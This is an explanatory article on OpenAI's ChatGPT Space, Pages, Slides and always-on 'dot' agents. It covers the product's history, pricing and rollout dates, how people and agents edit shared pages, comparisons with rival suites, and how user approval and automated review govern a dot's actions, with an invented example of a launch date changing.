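# ChatGPT Spaces and dots as a shared workspace for teams

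## What is ChatGPT Space, and what came before it?

ChatGPT Space is the part of ChatGPT, OpenAI's AI assistant, where people keep pages, files and slides and work on them with others. OpenAI launched it on 29 September 2026 at DevDay, the company's annual event. On the same day it introduced Pages (the documents people write in Space), personal agents called dots, and a plugin that takes notes in meetings. Within ChatGPT Space, a user can create any number of spaces, each for one project or team. Journalists often call the whole product "Spaces", as Hale (2026) did the day after the launch in *OpenAI launches ChatGPT Spaces to help humans and agents work together*, but OpenAI uses the singular "Space".

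### What OpenAI launched

A space starts out empty. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT release notes* (2026), its creator adds the material the project needs and shares the space with other people, who keep building on the same work. Most of the writing happens in pages, which Keverenge (2026) described in *ChatGPT’s new Space wants to replace the copy-paste dance with Google Docs* as editable documents that can hold text, images, charts, tables, files and interactive tools. A user can turn an existing conversation into a page, start from a template, or begin typing. Coworkers edit and comment on the same page, each with their own ChatGPT.

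A dot is an agent, an AI system that carries out a task in several steps using tools such as a browser or an email account. OpenAI's *Introducing dots* calls dots "always-on agents" because they can continue working toward a goal between conversations, while an ordinary chatbot waits for the next message. Each dot works for one user and has its own computer in the cloud. Dots connect to Space through its pages, where users can assign work to ChatGPT or to a dot in a comment.

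The fourth item, the Meetings plugin, takes notes on what people say in a call and saves a summary with action items in Space, where the user can keep it private or share it. A plugin is an installable package that gives ChatGPT instructions, connected apps or new panels for a particular kind of work. A connected app is an outside service, such as Slack or Google Drive, that a user or an organisation has let ChatGPT read or act in. ChatGPT's access depends on the connected account, the permissions the provider has approved and the organisation's settings, according to OpenAI's *Data sharing and privacy for apps in ChatGPT*.

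Suppose a team holds a call about a product launch. The plugin puts a summary of the call in Space, and one member asks ChatGPT to turn it into a page with a timeline. The others correct the dates and add comments. If a supplier later emails that member to say a part will be late, a dot with access to the member's email can update the page. People used to do each of these steps by hand, usually in different programs.

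Many of the rules differ for a managed workspace, which is an organisation's ChatGPT account on the Business, Enterprise or Edu (education) plan. Administrators set what members may do there. At launch, for example, sharing a space inside an Enterprise account was an opt-in preview.

Keverenge noted that in September, phone users could find, read and share pages but not create or edit them, and that a feature for keeping a page up to date automatically was not ready. Shared slides became available on 16 October to Pro, Business and Enterprise users who already had Space.

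### The copying problem

Keverenge described the routine that Space is supposed to end, in which someone brainstorms in ChatGPT, pastes the result into a document, shares it with coworkers for feedback and goes back to the chatbot for another round. Each move loses some context because the coworkers can't see the conversation that produced the document, and the chatbot doesn't have their comments.

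Google addressed the same problem by adding its Gemini models to its existing apps, including Docs, Sheets, Slides, Gmail and Drive. According to Keverenge, OpenAI emphasizes that its AI and agents work inside the shared workspace rather than only assisting alongside it. OpenAI has a commercial interest in drawing this distinction, and the practical difference may be small for a team that already writes in Google Docs with Gemini open next to the text.

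OpenAI had heard complaints about teamwork in ChatGPT long before Spaces. In February 2025, a user named einstein1 asked on the company's user forum, in the thread *Team Collaboration WORKSPACE in ChatGPT*, how colleagues could build on a project that one person had started in ChatGPT. A volunteer replied that they couldn't, and that projects were "more of a personal folder structure". Customers of ChatGPT Team, then the plan for groups of coworkers, also complained. One had taken the word "workspace" to mean that members could share team projects. Another found the plan "actually LESS collaborative than just having separate ChatGPT accounts", and thought it better to open a second login for a new colleague than to use the plan as sold. A third had connected Slack to OpenAI's models through an automation service, but still had no memory that carried over between chats.

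In a short thread, annoyed customers said they had expected a project that teammates could open with its files and history, and preferably a live conversation as well. One pointed out that Claude, the assistant from OpenAI's rival Anthropic, already let teammates share projects. The thread is too small a sample to show how common the frustration was.

### Projects, group chats and Library

OpenAI's first answer came about seven months after the thread began, when it made projects shareable. Projects dated from 2024 and kept related chats, files and instructions together, so users did not have to explain the background again in each new chat. On 25 September 2025, OpenAI's *More ways to work with your team and tools in ChatGPT* (2025) announced that members of Business, Enterprise and Edu accounts could share projects, and that personal plans would follow. Project creators could give teammates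 "chat" access, which let them use the project's chats, files and instructions, or "edit" access, which also let them change the instructions, add or remove files and invite others. Each shared project also had a private memory, so ChatGPT retained details that members gave it there and used them in later chats in the same project.

OpenAI acknowledged the limits of this first version. Members worked asynchronously. They could pick up where a colleague had left off, talk to ChatGPT alone, or copy a colleague's conversation and take it in a different direction. They shared background for the AI, but the draft itself stayed in one member's chat, and a group that wanted to polish it together had to move it elsewhere.

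Group chats addressed the request for a live conversation. OpenAI's *Introducing group chats in ChatGPT* (2025) described a pilot in a few regions that let friends, family or coworkers share one chat with ChatGPT, while each person's ChatGPT memory stayed private. On 20 November 2025, OpenAI extended the pilot to the Free, Go, Plus and Pro plans worldwide. It did not include the plans for organisations, whose customers had complained most strongly.

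The experiment ended less than eight months later. Since 9 July 2026 nobody has been able to create or join a new group chat, according to OpenAI's *Retiring group chats in ChatGPT*. Members can still read old chats and, outside the UK, send messages in them for as long as OpenAI leaves messaging on. OpenAI said it made the decision to keep the product simple and that it still wanted ChatGPT to become more collaborative. In explaining the decision, it did not say whether people had used group chats much.

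Space's most direct predecessor is Library, which began as a tool for individual users. SQ Magazine reported that OpenAI announced Library on 23 March 2026 as a tab that collected the documents, spreadsheets, presentations, PDFs and images a user had uploaded or created in ChatGPT. Windows Report's *OpenAI Adds 'Library' to ChatGPT for Easy File Access and Reuse* listed Plus, Pro and Business as the first plans to get it, and only outside the European Economic Area (EEA), Switzerland and the UK.

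OpenAI added sharing to Library on 9 September 2026. Owners could invite specific people to a file or folder as viewers or editors, or share it with their whole workspace. If someone uploads a file to another person's shared folder, the file belongs to the folder's owner, and the uploader loses it if the owner later removes their access. A day later, OpenAI let users browse Box, Dropbox and SharePoint from Library, as they already could with Google Drive.

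Less than three weeks after that, Space replaced Library for every account that received it. Accounts without Space keep Library, and OpenAI still maintains a help article for it. Space did not replace projects, which OpenAI's *Projects in ChatGPT* describes as a place for chats, files and instructions. Users can still share projects, so a team that uses both now has two shared places to keep files. It makes most sense to keep instructions and conversations in a project and the documents that people edit together in a space, but teams don't have to work that way.

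As a workaround, one participant in the forum thread had advised teams to build and share a custom GPT, a version of ChatGPT with its own files and instructions. On 11 September 2026, OpenAI announced that it also plans to retire custom GPTs and offer their makers a way to convert them into plugins.

### Plans, prices and dates

OpenAI released Space and dots in stages, and dots took longer to reach the cheaper plans. *OpenAI brings its collaborative Space hubs to Plus users* (Bonifacic, 2026) reported on 20 November that Space had reached the $20 plan, and *ChatGPT Space Rolls Out to Plus Users Worldwide* (Faisal, 2026) added that there was an age limit of 18. *OpenAI is testing Dots personal agents* (Dent, 2026) reported the same day as Bonifacic that dots had reached Plus only as a test. The full release followed on 2 December with OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*. For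 Enterprise, the most detailed record is Digital Matters' blog post *ChatGPT Dots Billing Moves to January 14, 2027 for Enterprise* (2026), which compares the wording of OpenAI's help page on 16 and 19 November.

| Date | Space | Dots | Monthly price of the plans | Source |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 29 September 2026 | Pro, Business and Enterprise, on the web and in the desktop app | Pro and Business Premium, users aged 18 and over; no Pro access in the EEA, Switzerland or the UK; Enterprise beta, off by default | Pro $100, $200 or $500; Business Premium seat $100 (annual billing) or $125 | OpenAI; OpenAI |
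| 18 November 2026 | No change | On by default in eligible Enterprise, Edu and Healthcare workspaces unless an administrator opts out | No fee for an Enterprise dot through 13 January 2027 | Digital Matters |
| 20 November 2026 | Plus worldwide, users aged 18 and over, in stages | Test with some Plus users, under way since 19 November | Plus $20 | Faisal; Dent |
| 2 December 2026 | No change | Plus, Pro, Business Standard and Business Premium worldwide, now including the EEA, Switzerland and the UK | Plus $20; Business Standard seat $20 (annual billing) or $25 | OpenAI; OpenAI |
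| 14 January 2027 (planned) | No change | Billing begins for all enabled Enterprise dots | Flat rates by type of work; no published amounts | Digital Matters |

At launch, a small company that wanted dots for five coworkers needed five Business Premium seats, which come to $500 a month at OpenAI's listed annual rate. Since 2 December it has needed only five Standard seats, which come to $100 a month in total but include less usage.

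The regional exclusion in the table applied to dots on Pro; OpenAI listed no such exclusion for Space. The launch list for Space omits Edu, although Edu counts as a managed workspace. The lack of access for free accounts is more awkward for people who work with outsiders. In late November, 凤凰网's *OpenAI宣布向ChatGPT Plus用户开放Spaces协作空间，支持多人共同编辑* (2026), a Chinese news report that cites OpenAI's help pages, noted that free users could not open shared pages or slides and that public links did not exist. A client or freelancer would need a paid account with Space to read a page, whereas anyone can read a Google Doc shared by public link.

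What a dot costs beyond the subscription is less clear. For the first month, OpenAI did not count dots towards the usage allowances of Pro, Business and Enterprise plans, and it promised to share terms for each plan afterwards. That month ended on 29 October. The release notes for that day announce larger allowances on Pro and Business Premium for ChatGPT Work and Codex, the parts of ChatGPT for longer office tasks and for programming, but give no terms for dots.

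OpenAI changed its billing terms for Enterprise customers in November. On 16 November, according to Digital Matters, OpenAI's help page still listed 18 November as the start of billing and offered a choice between flat rates and payment by consumption. By 19 November, OpenAI had moved the start to January and removed the consumption option. It kept the term that any work a dot delegates to ChatGPT Work or Codex is billed separately at standard rates. An Enterprise dot can therefore incur charges before its own billing starts, and since 18 November members have been able to create one unless an administrator had opted out.

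The expense of running dots also explains much of the wait for Plus. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse* that Adam Fry, who heads ChatGPT's consumer business, had called dots "compute-heavy" and said that a wider release would take a breakthrough in efficiency. In November OpenAI began routing some of a dot's tasks to models that need less computing power than GPT-6 Astra, the model behind dots at launch. It then released GPT-6.2 Sol, which costs about one-seventh as much as GPT-6 Astra on the harder everyday tasks, by OpenAI's own measure. A dot on the $20 plan in December may therefore run on different models from the dot a Pro subscriber tried in September, so early impressions may not carry over.

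## How do people and ChatGPT edit work together in a space?

Users open Space from ChatGPT's sidebar, where they can create a space and start adding content. The name can be confusing because in April OpenAI's *Using projects in ChatGPT* (2026) described projects, a separate feature, as "dedicated spaces".

### Filling a space

A space can hold uploaded files, images, pages, slides and files that ChatGPT has made. Users can sort these into folders and put subpages under a page, according to Digital Matters' *What Is ChatGPT Space?* (2026), a guide based on OpenAI's help pages. A team preparing a product launch might keep supplier contracts in a folder and its plan on a page, with a subpage for each country. Users can also ask ChatGPT to reorganize a space. That would save time in a space full of drafts, though coworkers may then have trouble finding familiar files.

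ChatGPT Work can make documents, spreadsheets and presentations, but they don't always end up in the space. According to OpenAI's help article on these files, those created in the cloud "may be saved to Library or Space", while those created locally through the desktop app may stay in a folder on the user's computer. If the user has connected Google Workspace, ChatGPT can also create a Google Doc, Sheet or Slides deck. A teammate who can't find a file in the space may have to ask the person who made it where it was saved.

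Storing a file in a space does not by itself let people edit it together there. Digital Matters noted in October that users could keep spreadsheets and slide decks in a space as files, but OpenAI had not yet released shared editing for either. OpenAI has since released it for slides. Text that several people need to work on should go on a page.

### Writing and revising a page

Converting a conversation into a page is useful when someone has already started the work in a chat. For example, after discussing launch dates with ChatGPT for half an hour, a user can turn the discussion into a draft plan and share the plan. OpenAI states in its release notes that sharing a page does not give other people access to the user's chats or memory, although anyone who can view the page can see the information on it.

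Pages can include things that an ordinary text document can't. TechRepublic's *ChatGPT Space Expands to Plus* (2026) gives the example of an interactive study guide, and OpenAI suggests adding a 3D model that readers can explore. Digital Matters mentions small trackers. A team could also put a simple cost calculator next to the paragraph explaining the budget instead of linking to a spreadsheet.

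People then edit the page by hand or ask ChatGPT to do it. ChatGPT can rewrite a section, add a chart or build an interactive element. Everyone with edit access can work on the page at the same time.

Users can also ask for changes through comments. An ordinary comment is a note to a coworker, but tagging ChatGPT turns it into an instruction, such as to cut a section to 100 words. Keverenge reported at the launch that users can also hand work to a dot in a comment. The role of Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, is less clear. Keverenge lists it with ChatGPT and dots as a source of help on pages, but describes handing over a comment only for ChatGPT and dots. When OpenAI described these functions again in November, it mentioned tagging ChatGPT and inviting a dot, but not Codex.

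### One page, but separate ChatGPTs

Everyone who edits a page sees the same text, but each person works on it with their own ChatGPT. Each person's exchanges with ChatGPT stay in their own account until something from them goes onto the page. In the group chats that OpenAI retired in July, everyone talked to a single assistant.

This lets people experiment in private. Someone can ask clumsy questions, reject four drafts and show the team only the fifth. A finance manager can have ChatGPT check a figure against a spreadsheet that the rest of the team isn't allowed to open. The team also doesn't have to agree on how to instruct a shared assistant.

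The drawback is that coworkers see the result of a conversation but not the conversation itself. Suppose Ana asks ChatGPT to update the launch budget, and it raises the total from $40,000 to $55,000 because of a supplier's quote in her email. Ben sees the new figure on the page but can't tell whether it came from the quote, an outdated file or a mistake by the model. If he asks his own ChatGPT to check, it won't have access to Ana's email and may give him a different answer. Ana can avoid the problem by writing the source beside the figure, but OpenAI does not say in its release notes that ChatGPT will do this for her.

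ChatGPT Spaces fixes only half of the copying problem that Keverenge described. People no longer have to paste feedback back into a chat, but coworkers still can't see the reasoning behind a draft.

Tagging ChatGPT in a comment helps somewhat, because others can then read the request on the page. A team that wants a record of why its text changed could ask for important changes in comments and try out ideas in private chats. In a shared project, by contrast, members can use one another's chats.

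### Slides

ChatGPT Slides, which OpenAI released on 16 October, works much the same way for presentations. A user starts from a conversation, files or an outline, and can supply an example deck for ChatGPT to imitate in style and layout. The user can then change text, images, shapes and charts directly or ask ChatGPT to change them. Teammates can edit the same deck in real time and leave comments that everyone working on it can see.

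The presenter can show the slides directly from ChatGPT. On the web, users can also export them to PowerPoint, PDF or Google Slides, and the desktop app can open them in PowerPoint or Keynote if those programs are installed. Before the release, OpenAI promised that exports to PowerPoint and Google Slides would keep "formatting intact", according to Digital Matters. A team presenting from PowerPoint should still check the exported file beforehand, since a chart or an unusual font could shift. OpenAI's release notes don't describe a way to bring changes made to an exported copy back into the space, so if a client edits the PowerPoint file, the team will have to reconcile two versions.

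Making a new presentation can still require leaving Space. At release, OpenAI told users to ask ChatGPT in Work to create a presentation in Space. Barlow (2026), in *I tried ChatGPT Space, OpenAI’s answer to Google Docs*, liked the product until making a presentation required going back to chat. This is one reviewer's experience, but it is consistent with OpenAI's instructions, and the extra step is awkward for a product meant to reduce switching back and forth.

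### Spreadsheets, phones and automatic updates

By the end of November, OpenAI had not announced the release of Sheets, the shared spreadsheets it had promised at the launch. In mid-November, its index of help articles, *ChatGPT*, included a guide to making slides together but none to Sheets in Space. Fortune's early coverage said people could create spreadsheets in Space, but Digital Matters pointed out that OpenAI's help article still listed Sheets as "coming soon".

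For now, a team can put a table on a page or store a spreadsheet in the space as a file. A team that needs formulas and joint editing is better off using Excel or Google Sheets, and OpenAI offers a version of ChatGPT that works in both.

On 20 November, OpenAI announced that people could also create and edit pages on iOS and Android, according to *ChatGPT — 更新紀錄*, the Chinese-language edition of its release notes. The announcement mentioned editing only for pages, and OpenAI had released Slides for the web and the desktop app, so changing a deck may still require a computer.

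The same announcement covered automatic updates. Since 20 November, users have been able to set pages and slides to update automatically from their connected apps. OpenAI's examples include a project plan that stays current with decisions from Slack. The function matches the "Keep updated" feature for pages that was missing at launch, although OpenAI did not use that name in the announcement. Keverenge had reported at launch that dots could keep shared work current as plans changed, which made it easy to conclude that pages already updated themselves.

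A page updates from its sources only if someone sets it up to do so. In its announcement, OpenAI did not explain how often a page checks its sources, whether it marks what has changed, or what happens when an update contradicts something a coworker typed.

In September, OpenAI released a related feature that lets supported plugins start an automated task when something changes in a connected app, such as when a message arrives in a particular channel. OpenAI has not said whether pages use the same mechanism or check for changes on a timer.

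If two people in Slack discuss moving the launch to May and then drop the idea, an update based on only the first half of their exchange could put the wrong date in a shared plan. Until OpenAI explains more, it would be safer for a person to check automatic changes to dates, prices and promises to customers.

### Simultaneous edits and undo

OpenAI has described simultaneous editing only in general terms. Several people can work on a page or a deck at once, but the release notes do not explain what happens when ChatGPT rewrites a paragraph while a colleague is typing in it. Two coworkers might also ask their own ChatGPTs for opposite changes to the same passage. People typing in the same sentence usually notice each other quickly, but an AI model can replace a whole section at once, so a conflict could erase more work.

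OpenAI's release notes on pages and slides also don't cover version history or undoing an AI edit. Both functions may exist, since release notes often leave out routine features and almost every text editor has an undo command. But OpenAI has documented version restoration for ChatGPT Sites, which are websites that people build in ChatGPT. In August, its *ChatGPT Business* release notes listed it among the controls available to site owners.

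Version history matters more to a team than undo. Undo usually reverses the latest steps, while version history lets people return to yesterday's text after several coworkers and agents have changed it. Google Docs has had version history for years. A cautious team could test what Space does on an unimportant page, and copy an important page before asking ChatGPT to rewrite it.

### Comparison with Google, Microsoft and Notion

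Many teams already have a place to write together with AI. The main alternatives to ChatGPT Spaces are Google Workspace with Gemini, Microsoft 365 with its assistant Copilot, and Notion, an app where coworkers keep linked pages and databases.

| Product | Where documents live | How the AI contributes | Export |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Space | In ChatGPT | Edits pages and slides on request, including requests in comments; can update them automatically | Slides to PowerPoint, PDF and Google Slides; no format announced for pages in the release notes |
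| Google Workspace with Gemini | Google Drive | In Slides, generates material that the user can preview and insert | Slides to PowerPoint and PDF, among others |
| Microsoft 365 Copilot | OneDrive or SharePoint | Edits PowerPoint decks directly; helps refine Copilot Pages | Decks are already PowerPoint files |
| Notion | In Notion | Writes and edits pages | Pages to PDF, HTML and Markdown |

OpenAI claims that its AI works inside the workspace, while rivals' AI assists from the side. This claim conflates where the AI appears on the screen with whether it can change the document.

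Gemini in Google Slides comes closest to OpenAI's description of its rivals. According to Google's help pages, Gemini generates text, an image or a slide, and the user can preview it, then insert it or ask for another. This is slower than letting the AI edit the deck, but it lets a person check new material before coworkers see it, which is a sensible precaution in a shared document.

OpenAI's description is much less accurate for Microsoft. Copilot can edit a PowerPoint presentation directly, and customers with a commercial Copilot subscription can choose between OpenAI and Anthropic models to do it. A team can therefore have an OpenAI model edit its slides without moving them to Space.

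Microsoft also has a close counterpart to OpenAI's Pages, called Copilot Pages. People can edit these pages together and refine them with Copilot. Work and school accounts with SharePoint or OneDrive storage can use Copilot Pages, even without a Microsoft 365 Copilot license. An organization that already pays for Microsoft 365 may be able to try it at no extra cost, whereas everyone who opens a page in a space needs a paid ChatGPT account.

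Like Space, Notion lets coworkers edit pages together and nest one page under another. Since September 2025, it has also had an AI agent that can create and edit pages. OpenAI offers a Notion app that lets ChatGPT search the Notion pages a user has permission to see, so a team can consult its pages from ChatGPT without moving them.

OpenAI's own products weaken the distinction further, because their assistants can change a document from a sidebar. The assistant in OpenAI's *ChatGPT for PowerPoint* can create and revise slides in the deck this way. ChatGPT for Word can draft text, revise a selected passage and adjust headings from its sidebar, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Enterprise and Edu release notes*.

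OpenAI also seems to expect many customers to keep using the programs they have. Its tutorial *Creating slides and docs* shows how to turn the transcript of a weekly meeting into a summary for managers. It uses Google Docs and Google Slides, and suggests Word and PowerPoint as alternatives.

OpenAI's agents support its claim better. In Space, a user can assign a task in a comment, invite a dot to a page or have the page follow a Slack channel without repeated requests. A sidebar that waits for requests does less. But a dot is one user's agent, and each person's conversations with ChatGPT stay outside the shared page, so the AI is less a part of the shared workspace than OpenAI implies. Rivals are also adding agents. Microsoft, for example, is combining Copilot's chat and Cowork in a new starting screen.

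For most teams, where they already keep their documents will probably matter more than where the AI is. A group that already drafts in ChatGPT and shares its work only among paying users can avoid a lot of copying by using Space. A group with years of files in Google Drive or SharePoint would have to split its work between two places, and should find out how to export its pages from Space before putting much into them.

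## What is a dot, and how does it work on shared material?

Someone who manages a launch plan might ask a dot to keep it accurate. Between conversations, the dot could look for changes, prepare corrections and come back with questions. According to OpenAI's *Getting started with your dot*, users choose what their dot may do on its own, review its work and can pause it at any time.

In an Enterprise workspace, each member can create one personal dot. A launch team of five could have five dots, each connected to different apps and following different instructions. Keverenge (2026), in *OpenAI's answer to Meta Muse is a cute AI agent*, noted that OpenAI presents dots as colourful, fuzzy characters that users can name. A dot's abilities depend on its model, its computer, its memory and the apps its user has connected, not on its appearance.

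### The parts of a dot

A language model chooses each step a dot takes. At launch, that model was GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI had been preparing a newer version, GPT-6.1 Astra, but delayed it over safety concerns less than a day before introducing dots, according to TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents*.

One assignment to a dot may pass through several models, because OpenAI now routes some tasks to less demanding models and a dot can delegate to ChatGPT Work and Codex, which offer several models of their own. This makes it harder to establish which model runs a dot. The release of the GPT-6.2 models in November doesn't settle the question, since OpenAI's *GPT-6.2* introduces them for Codex, ChatGPT Work and the interface that outside developers use, but doesn't list dots.

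A dot's cloud computer includes a browser, so the dot can do research or test code while its user's laptop is closed. *OpenAI launches Dots, always-on AI agents in ChatGPT* (Riley, 2026) reports that the user can open the cloud computer at any time to see what the dot is doing. With permission, a dot can also work directly on the user's laptop, which gives it much wider access because a laptop usually holds files and signed-in accounts that the user never chose to connect to the dot.

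According to *Dots opens up* (Ortiz, 2026), dots have been able to sign in to websites with ChatGPT's own password manager or with 1Password since 2 December. OpenAI's August release notes describe a related arrangement for ChatGPT Work, in which the user enters the password on a login screen, the model never sees it, and the session may stay open for later tasks. If a dot's sessions also stay open, a login from one job will still be available during the next.

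A new dot starts with context from its user's ChatGPT memory and learns from feedback how the user likes to work. OpenAI's *ChatGPT Training* includes a 15-minute walkthrough on giving a dot context, setting expectations and correcting its work. Starting from memory saves the user from repeating that context, but it can carry over old information. If a user told ChatGPT in June that a manager approves all launch dates, and someone else has since taken over, the dot may still treat the old manager's approval as final.

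Users can connect their dots to more than 4,000 apps through OpenAI's plugins. If only one of two coworkers has connected the company's calendar, their dots can give different answers to the same question, just as their separate ChatGPTs can.

### How users reach a dot

Users can message or call their dot in ChatGPT on a computer or phone, or write to it in Slack or Microsoft Teams. It's the same dot in each place, and it keeps the context. In Riley's example, someone starts a project in ChatGPT and then passes it to a team in Slack without briefing the dot again.

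On 28 October, OpenAI began a beta test that lets Pro users in the United States text with their dots. It works through iMessage on iPhones and RCS, a newer alternative to SMS, on Android. The dot can text its user without being asked, and it has the same memory and plugins as in the ChatGPT app. According to OpenAI's release notes, only the user can text the dot, and the dot can't text anyone else or read the user's other conversations. OpenAI sends and receives the texts through another company, Linq.

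Two more channels were still plans in early December. Keverenge (2026) reported in *OpenAI brings its always-on Dots AI agents to ChatGPT Plus users worldwide* that dots would soon have their own email addresses, so a user could copy the dot in on a message. OpenAI is also working on letting dots join meetings, where they would take notes, answer their user's questions privately and start on follow-up tasks. Of these functions, the Meetings plugin currently covers only note-taking.

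The choice of channel matters most when a dot needs an answer. A user can approve a small correction by text message, but a long change to a shared plan is hard to check on a phone, so it would be sensible to open the page itself before agreeing.

### From a goal to a finished task

The user usually starts with a goal. OpenAI's help article suggests preparing a presentation, turning an interview transcript into show notes and social media posts, or improving an app. The user then connects the apps that hold the relevant information and tells the dot what it may do on its own.

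A dot can also start without a goal. Ortiz set one up by tapping a tab in the phone app and, without entering anything else, began to receive notifications about things it had found. This may be enough for personal errands, but a specific instruction is better for work that affects a team. A vague one like "keep the plan current" doesn't specify which sources to use or who is allowed to change a date.

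When a dot has no assigned task, it looks through its user's apps for ways to help, which OpenAI calls proactive research. The dot's connections to those apps are read-only during this time, so it can read a Slack thread or a calendar but can't reply or move a meeting. *OpenAI Dots Run Read-Only Research When Nobody Is Asking* (Southern, 2026) reports that OpenAI's help pages also allow for scheduled checks between conversations. The timing of these checks matters for shared work because a dot that looked at Slack once a day could report a new date after coworkers had already acted on the old one.

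An automated task that starts when a message arrives is more predictable than a dot for a single Slack channel. A dot is more useful when nobody knows in advance where the important message will appear.

The read-only limit applies only to a dot's proactive research. Once a user assigns a task, the dot may have to change a file or send a message to finish it. A standing instruction to maintain a plan probably counts as an assigned task, so users shouldn't rely on the limit to protect the plan. They need to set a rule about editing it.

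When a dot finds something useful, it can prepare work before asking for a decision. Riley describes an early tester who had forgotten to bill a publication. His dot prepared the invoice and sent it only after he approved. In OpenAI's example, a television drops in price by $300 a few weeks after the user bought it. The dot checks the shop's price-match policy and starts a refund request once the user agrees. Preparing the work first saves time and lets the user judge an actual invoice instead of a general suggestion. It can also make approval too easy, since a finished document looks as if someone has already checked it.

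The dot then carries out the approved step and reports back. It can send progress updates and questions while it works. On 2 December, OpenAI introduced an activity view where users can follow, stop or redirect background work. If a dot is working toward the wrong goal, the user can correct it without waiting for a finished result.

### Which actions need approval

Users approve some of a dot's actions. OpenAI also runs an automated check called auto-review on any action that could affect a user's accounts or share information, and the dot can't go ahead until the action passes. A monitoring system can pause or stop a dot over a safety concern. OpenAI tells users to review consequential work because dots "can still make mistakes".

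OpenAI's tests of GPT-6 Astra give some support for using both human approval and automated review. In one evaluation, Astra produced unintended outcomes 89% less often than OpenAI's older GPT-5.6 Sol and 74.7% less often than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. Adding confirmation requests and automated review improved the results further. These figures come from the company that sells the model, and because they are relative, they don't show how many unintended outcomes remained. A dot that works for weeks on one goal also has more chances to go wrong than a model doing a single test task.

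At launch, Keverenge described the general rule as approval before sensitive actions. "Sensitive" is vague, so the specific cases are more informative.

| Action | What happens first | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Reading connected apps during proactive research | The user connects the app; access is read-only | Riley |
| Working on the user's laptop | The user gives permission | Riley |
| Making a purchase through ChatGPT Wallet in the US | The user approves the purchase | Keverenge |
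| Requesting a refund | The user approves the request | An example from OpenAI |
| Sending an invoice | The user approved it in the reported case | One tester's experience, in Riley |
| Other actions that could affect accounts or share information | Auto-review checks the action | Riley |
| Editing a page in a space | No rule for dots in the launch notes on Pages | OpenAI |

Purchases are the clearest case. The invoice and the refund suggest that a dot also waits before dealing with another business for its user, but one anecdote and one promotional example don't show that this is the default for every account.

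The last row matters most for teams. OpenAI could reasonably treat an edit to a shared page as sharing information and run auto-review on it, but the user still might not see the change before it is made. Anyone who wants to approve such edits can tell the dot so.

Users can change much of this. They decide which apps to connect and what the dot may do alone. They can also set their preferences through "Custom Rules", as OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026) calls them. OpenAI lists these rules separately from the check that happens before a dot acts. A user might let a dot file meeting notes without asking but require approval for anything that goes to a client. In a managed workspace, the organisation's settings can narrow these choices.

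How much approval a dot should need depends on how easily someone can reverse its mistakes. Asking about every small edit would defeat the purpose of having a dot, and a user who gets thirty requests a day will probably stop reading them. A spelling correction on a draft needs no approval, but a change to a date that suppliers and journalists will act on does need it.

### What a dot can do in a space

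OpenAI has said more about dots and Space separately than about how they work together. Its launch notes for Space and Pages don't mention dots, and its note on dots says users will get results to review but doesn't mention a space. The best-documented ways to use the two together are inviting a dot to a page and assigning it work in a comment.

Both functions require the dot to read the page, but during proactive research a dot may not read every space its user belongs to. The published accounts of that research cover connected apps, such as Slack, whereas Space is part of ChatGPT itself. A user who wants a dot to watch a plan should name the page rather than assume the dot will find it.

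Keverenge reported that dots can keep shared work current, but the evidence for this is weaker. OpenAI's help article comes close with an example in which a dot gathers data and customer feedback for a presentation, investigates what has changed and updates the slides as new information arrives. This is a suggested use, and OpenAI doesn't say that the slides are in a space or that several people are editing them.

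OpenAI's stories about its own staff have less to do with shared documents. According to Riley, when someone reports a bug in OpenAI's Slack, dots immediately start investigating, and they turn new designs into working apps while employees concentrate on customer feedback. OpenAI makes the product and chose which cases to publicise. The stories suggest that dots can act on messages in a shared channel, but they don't show how well a dot maintains a page that five people are editing.

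A team can also keep a page current with automatic updates. These belong to the page, while a dot belongs to one person. If that person goes on leave and pauses the dot, the plan may become outdated without anyone noticing. But a dot's user can tell it to ask before changing anything, and can explain in ordinary language which changes matter. Automatic updates seem better for figures from one reliable source, while a dot is better for information that someone has to interpret, such as a discussion about a date.

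Using automatic updates and a dot on the same paragraph would be risky, because an update could restore a date from Slack that the dot's user had just rejected.

### An illustrative example: the launch date changes

This invented example assumes that the functions described above work together as OpenAI intends. Ana maintains a page in a space. The page contains her team's launch plan, which gives 14 April as the launch date. She has connected Slack to her dot and asked the dot to keep the plan accurate, but to get her approval before changing the page.

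Ben writes in the launch channel that the packaging is late and suggests 5 May instead. Two colleagues respond with a thumbs-up. Ana is in a meeting and misses the thread. Her dot reads it, finds that the plan gives a different date, and drafts a correction that also moves the press release and staff training back by three weeks. It sends Ana the draft with a link to the thread.

| Step | Where a person decides | What the dot could misread |
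|---|---|---|
| Ana sets up the task | Ana chooses the goal, the app and the rule about approval | "Keep the plan accurate" could seem to cover dates that other people manage |
| Ben suggests 5 May | The team decides whether to move the launch | A thumbs-up could mean agreement, or only that someone has read the message |
| The dot compares the thread with the plan | No one | It could take a suggestion for a decision, or miss a conversation outside Slack |
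| The dot drafts the correction | No one | It could move a date that doesn't depend on the launch, such as a booking for a venue |
| The dot asks Ana | Ana approves, edits or rejects the draft | Its summary could leave out a colleague's doubts |
| The dot changes the page and reports back | Ana checks the result | It could replace an edit that a coworker made after the dot wrote its draft |

Before approving, Ana asks Ben about the date. He explains that only the German packaging is late. Ana changes the draft so that Germany launches on 5 May and every other country keeps 14 April, then approves it. The dot updates the page and tells her it has finished.

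Ben didn't mention Germany in the thread, because everyone who replied already knew which packaging he meant. A more capable model might have asked whether the delay affected every country, but it couldn't have found the answer in Slack. Ana got it in a minute by asking a colleague.

Auto-review probably wouldn't have prevented the mistake. OpenAI describes a similar automated review in ChatGPT Work and Codex as looking for potentially unsafe or unauthorised actions. Changing a date on a page that Ana asked her dot to maintain is neither, even if the date is wrong, so in this example Ana is the only check on whether the information is true.

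Her approval is useful only if she can see what she is approving. A message that quotes Ben's suggestion, lists every date that would change and notes that nobody has confirmed the decision would encourage her to ask questions, whereas one saying only that the launch has moved to 5 May would encourage her to agree. She can request the more detailed message when she sets up the task, and correct the dot if it leaves something out.

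If Ana had allowed her dot to edit without asking, it would have put the wrong date straight onto the page. Someone could change the date back in a few seconds, but a colleague might already have given 5 May to a French retailer, so a mistaken date in a shared plan can be harder to reverse than it looks.

If Ben also has a dot, it could read the same thread and prepare its own correction, perhaps with different dates for the training. Ana and Ben could then each approve a reasonable change and leave the page inconsistent. They can avoid this by agreeing that only Ana's dot maintains the plan.

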